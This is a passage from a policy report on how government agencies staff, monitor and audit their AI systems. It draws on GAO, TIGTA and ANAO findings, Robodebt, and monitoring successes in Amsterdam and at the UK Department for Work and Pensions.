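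The Defense Department's staff shortage looks more like a choice. In 2023 it authorised ten posts in the division that oversees responsible AI. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff were busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still unfinished.

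Other agencies report similar difficulties. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that it struggled to hire AI staff, find the budget and technical resources, and comply with federal policy. In interviews with GAO, officials who buy AI for several departments named "early testing and continuous evaluation" among their main challenges.

These complaints seem sincere, but they don't excuse doing nothing. The fictional benefits office could check 1,000 unflagged claims a year with slightly more than one full-time caseworker. A manager with forty caseworkers who assigns none to these checks has chosen to prioritise other work.

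### Reasons not to look

Some agencies may prefer not to find errors. Under M-25-21, an office that finds 550 wrong flags a month has to apply appropriate mitigations. It can avoid having to explain that number by never counting the errors. It then risks a critical audit, but the IRS's experience suggests that the usual consequence is a recommendation and a new deadline.

Participants at the NIST workshops spoke of a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said some organisations gain from keeping information private even when it would be useful to others. One participant doubted whether outsiders could trust a body that monitors its own compliance. Customers may also not want to pay suppliers extra for monitoring.

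Audits can't settle how common this is, because the records are missing whether officials were overworked or reluctant. Robodebt showed that officials do sometimes hide what they know, but establishing that took a royal commission and a corruption inquiry, with powers that an ordinary audit team doesn't have. Low priority, made worse by staff cuts, could explain the IRS findings without bad faith. A better test would be to give an agency the staff and clear instructions to draw a random audit sample, and see whether it does.

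### Do agencies fix what auditors find?

Agencies nearly always accepted the recommendations. The Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven of ANAO's. The IRS agreed to both of TIGTA's recommendations on its five high-impact systems. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, it also agreed to all eight in GAO's 2026 review. The Defense Department agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the working council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

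Agencies that agree with a recommendation don't always act on it quickly. TIGTA published *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* in November 2024, and the IRS introduced its AI governance policy 15 months later. GAO still lists both of its new recommendations to the Defense Department as open. Its earlier AI recommendations are also open, and GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry them out.

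TIGTA could also ask for more in its recommendations. The IRS could satisfy the first one by completing its impact assessments and still not know how many honest taxpayers its models pick out by mistake. To find out, an auditor would have to check the models' results in a sample of cases. TIGTA did something similar on a small scale with the chatbot, and that audit led to corrections of particular faults.

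### When monitoring caught an error early

Monitoring has worked in some public bodies. Amsterdam noticed the reversed bias in its welfare model within the three-month pilot, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions decided to retrain its advances model after comparing the people it flagged. The British decision came later in the model's life, as the model had been in use since 2022.

Both bodies had decided to compare groups, and both had someone who could act on the result. Neither waited for complaints.

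Two cases can't show how often monitoring succeeds, and successes are harder to find than failures. Robodebt led to a royal commission, court judgments and years of newspaper articles. If a nightly test catches a faulty payslip reader before it changes anyone's payment, that success may be recorded only in a maintenance log.
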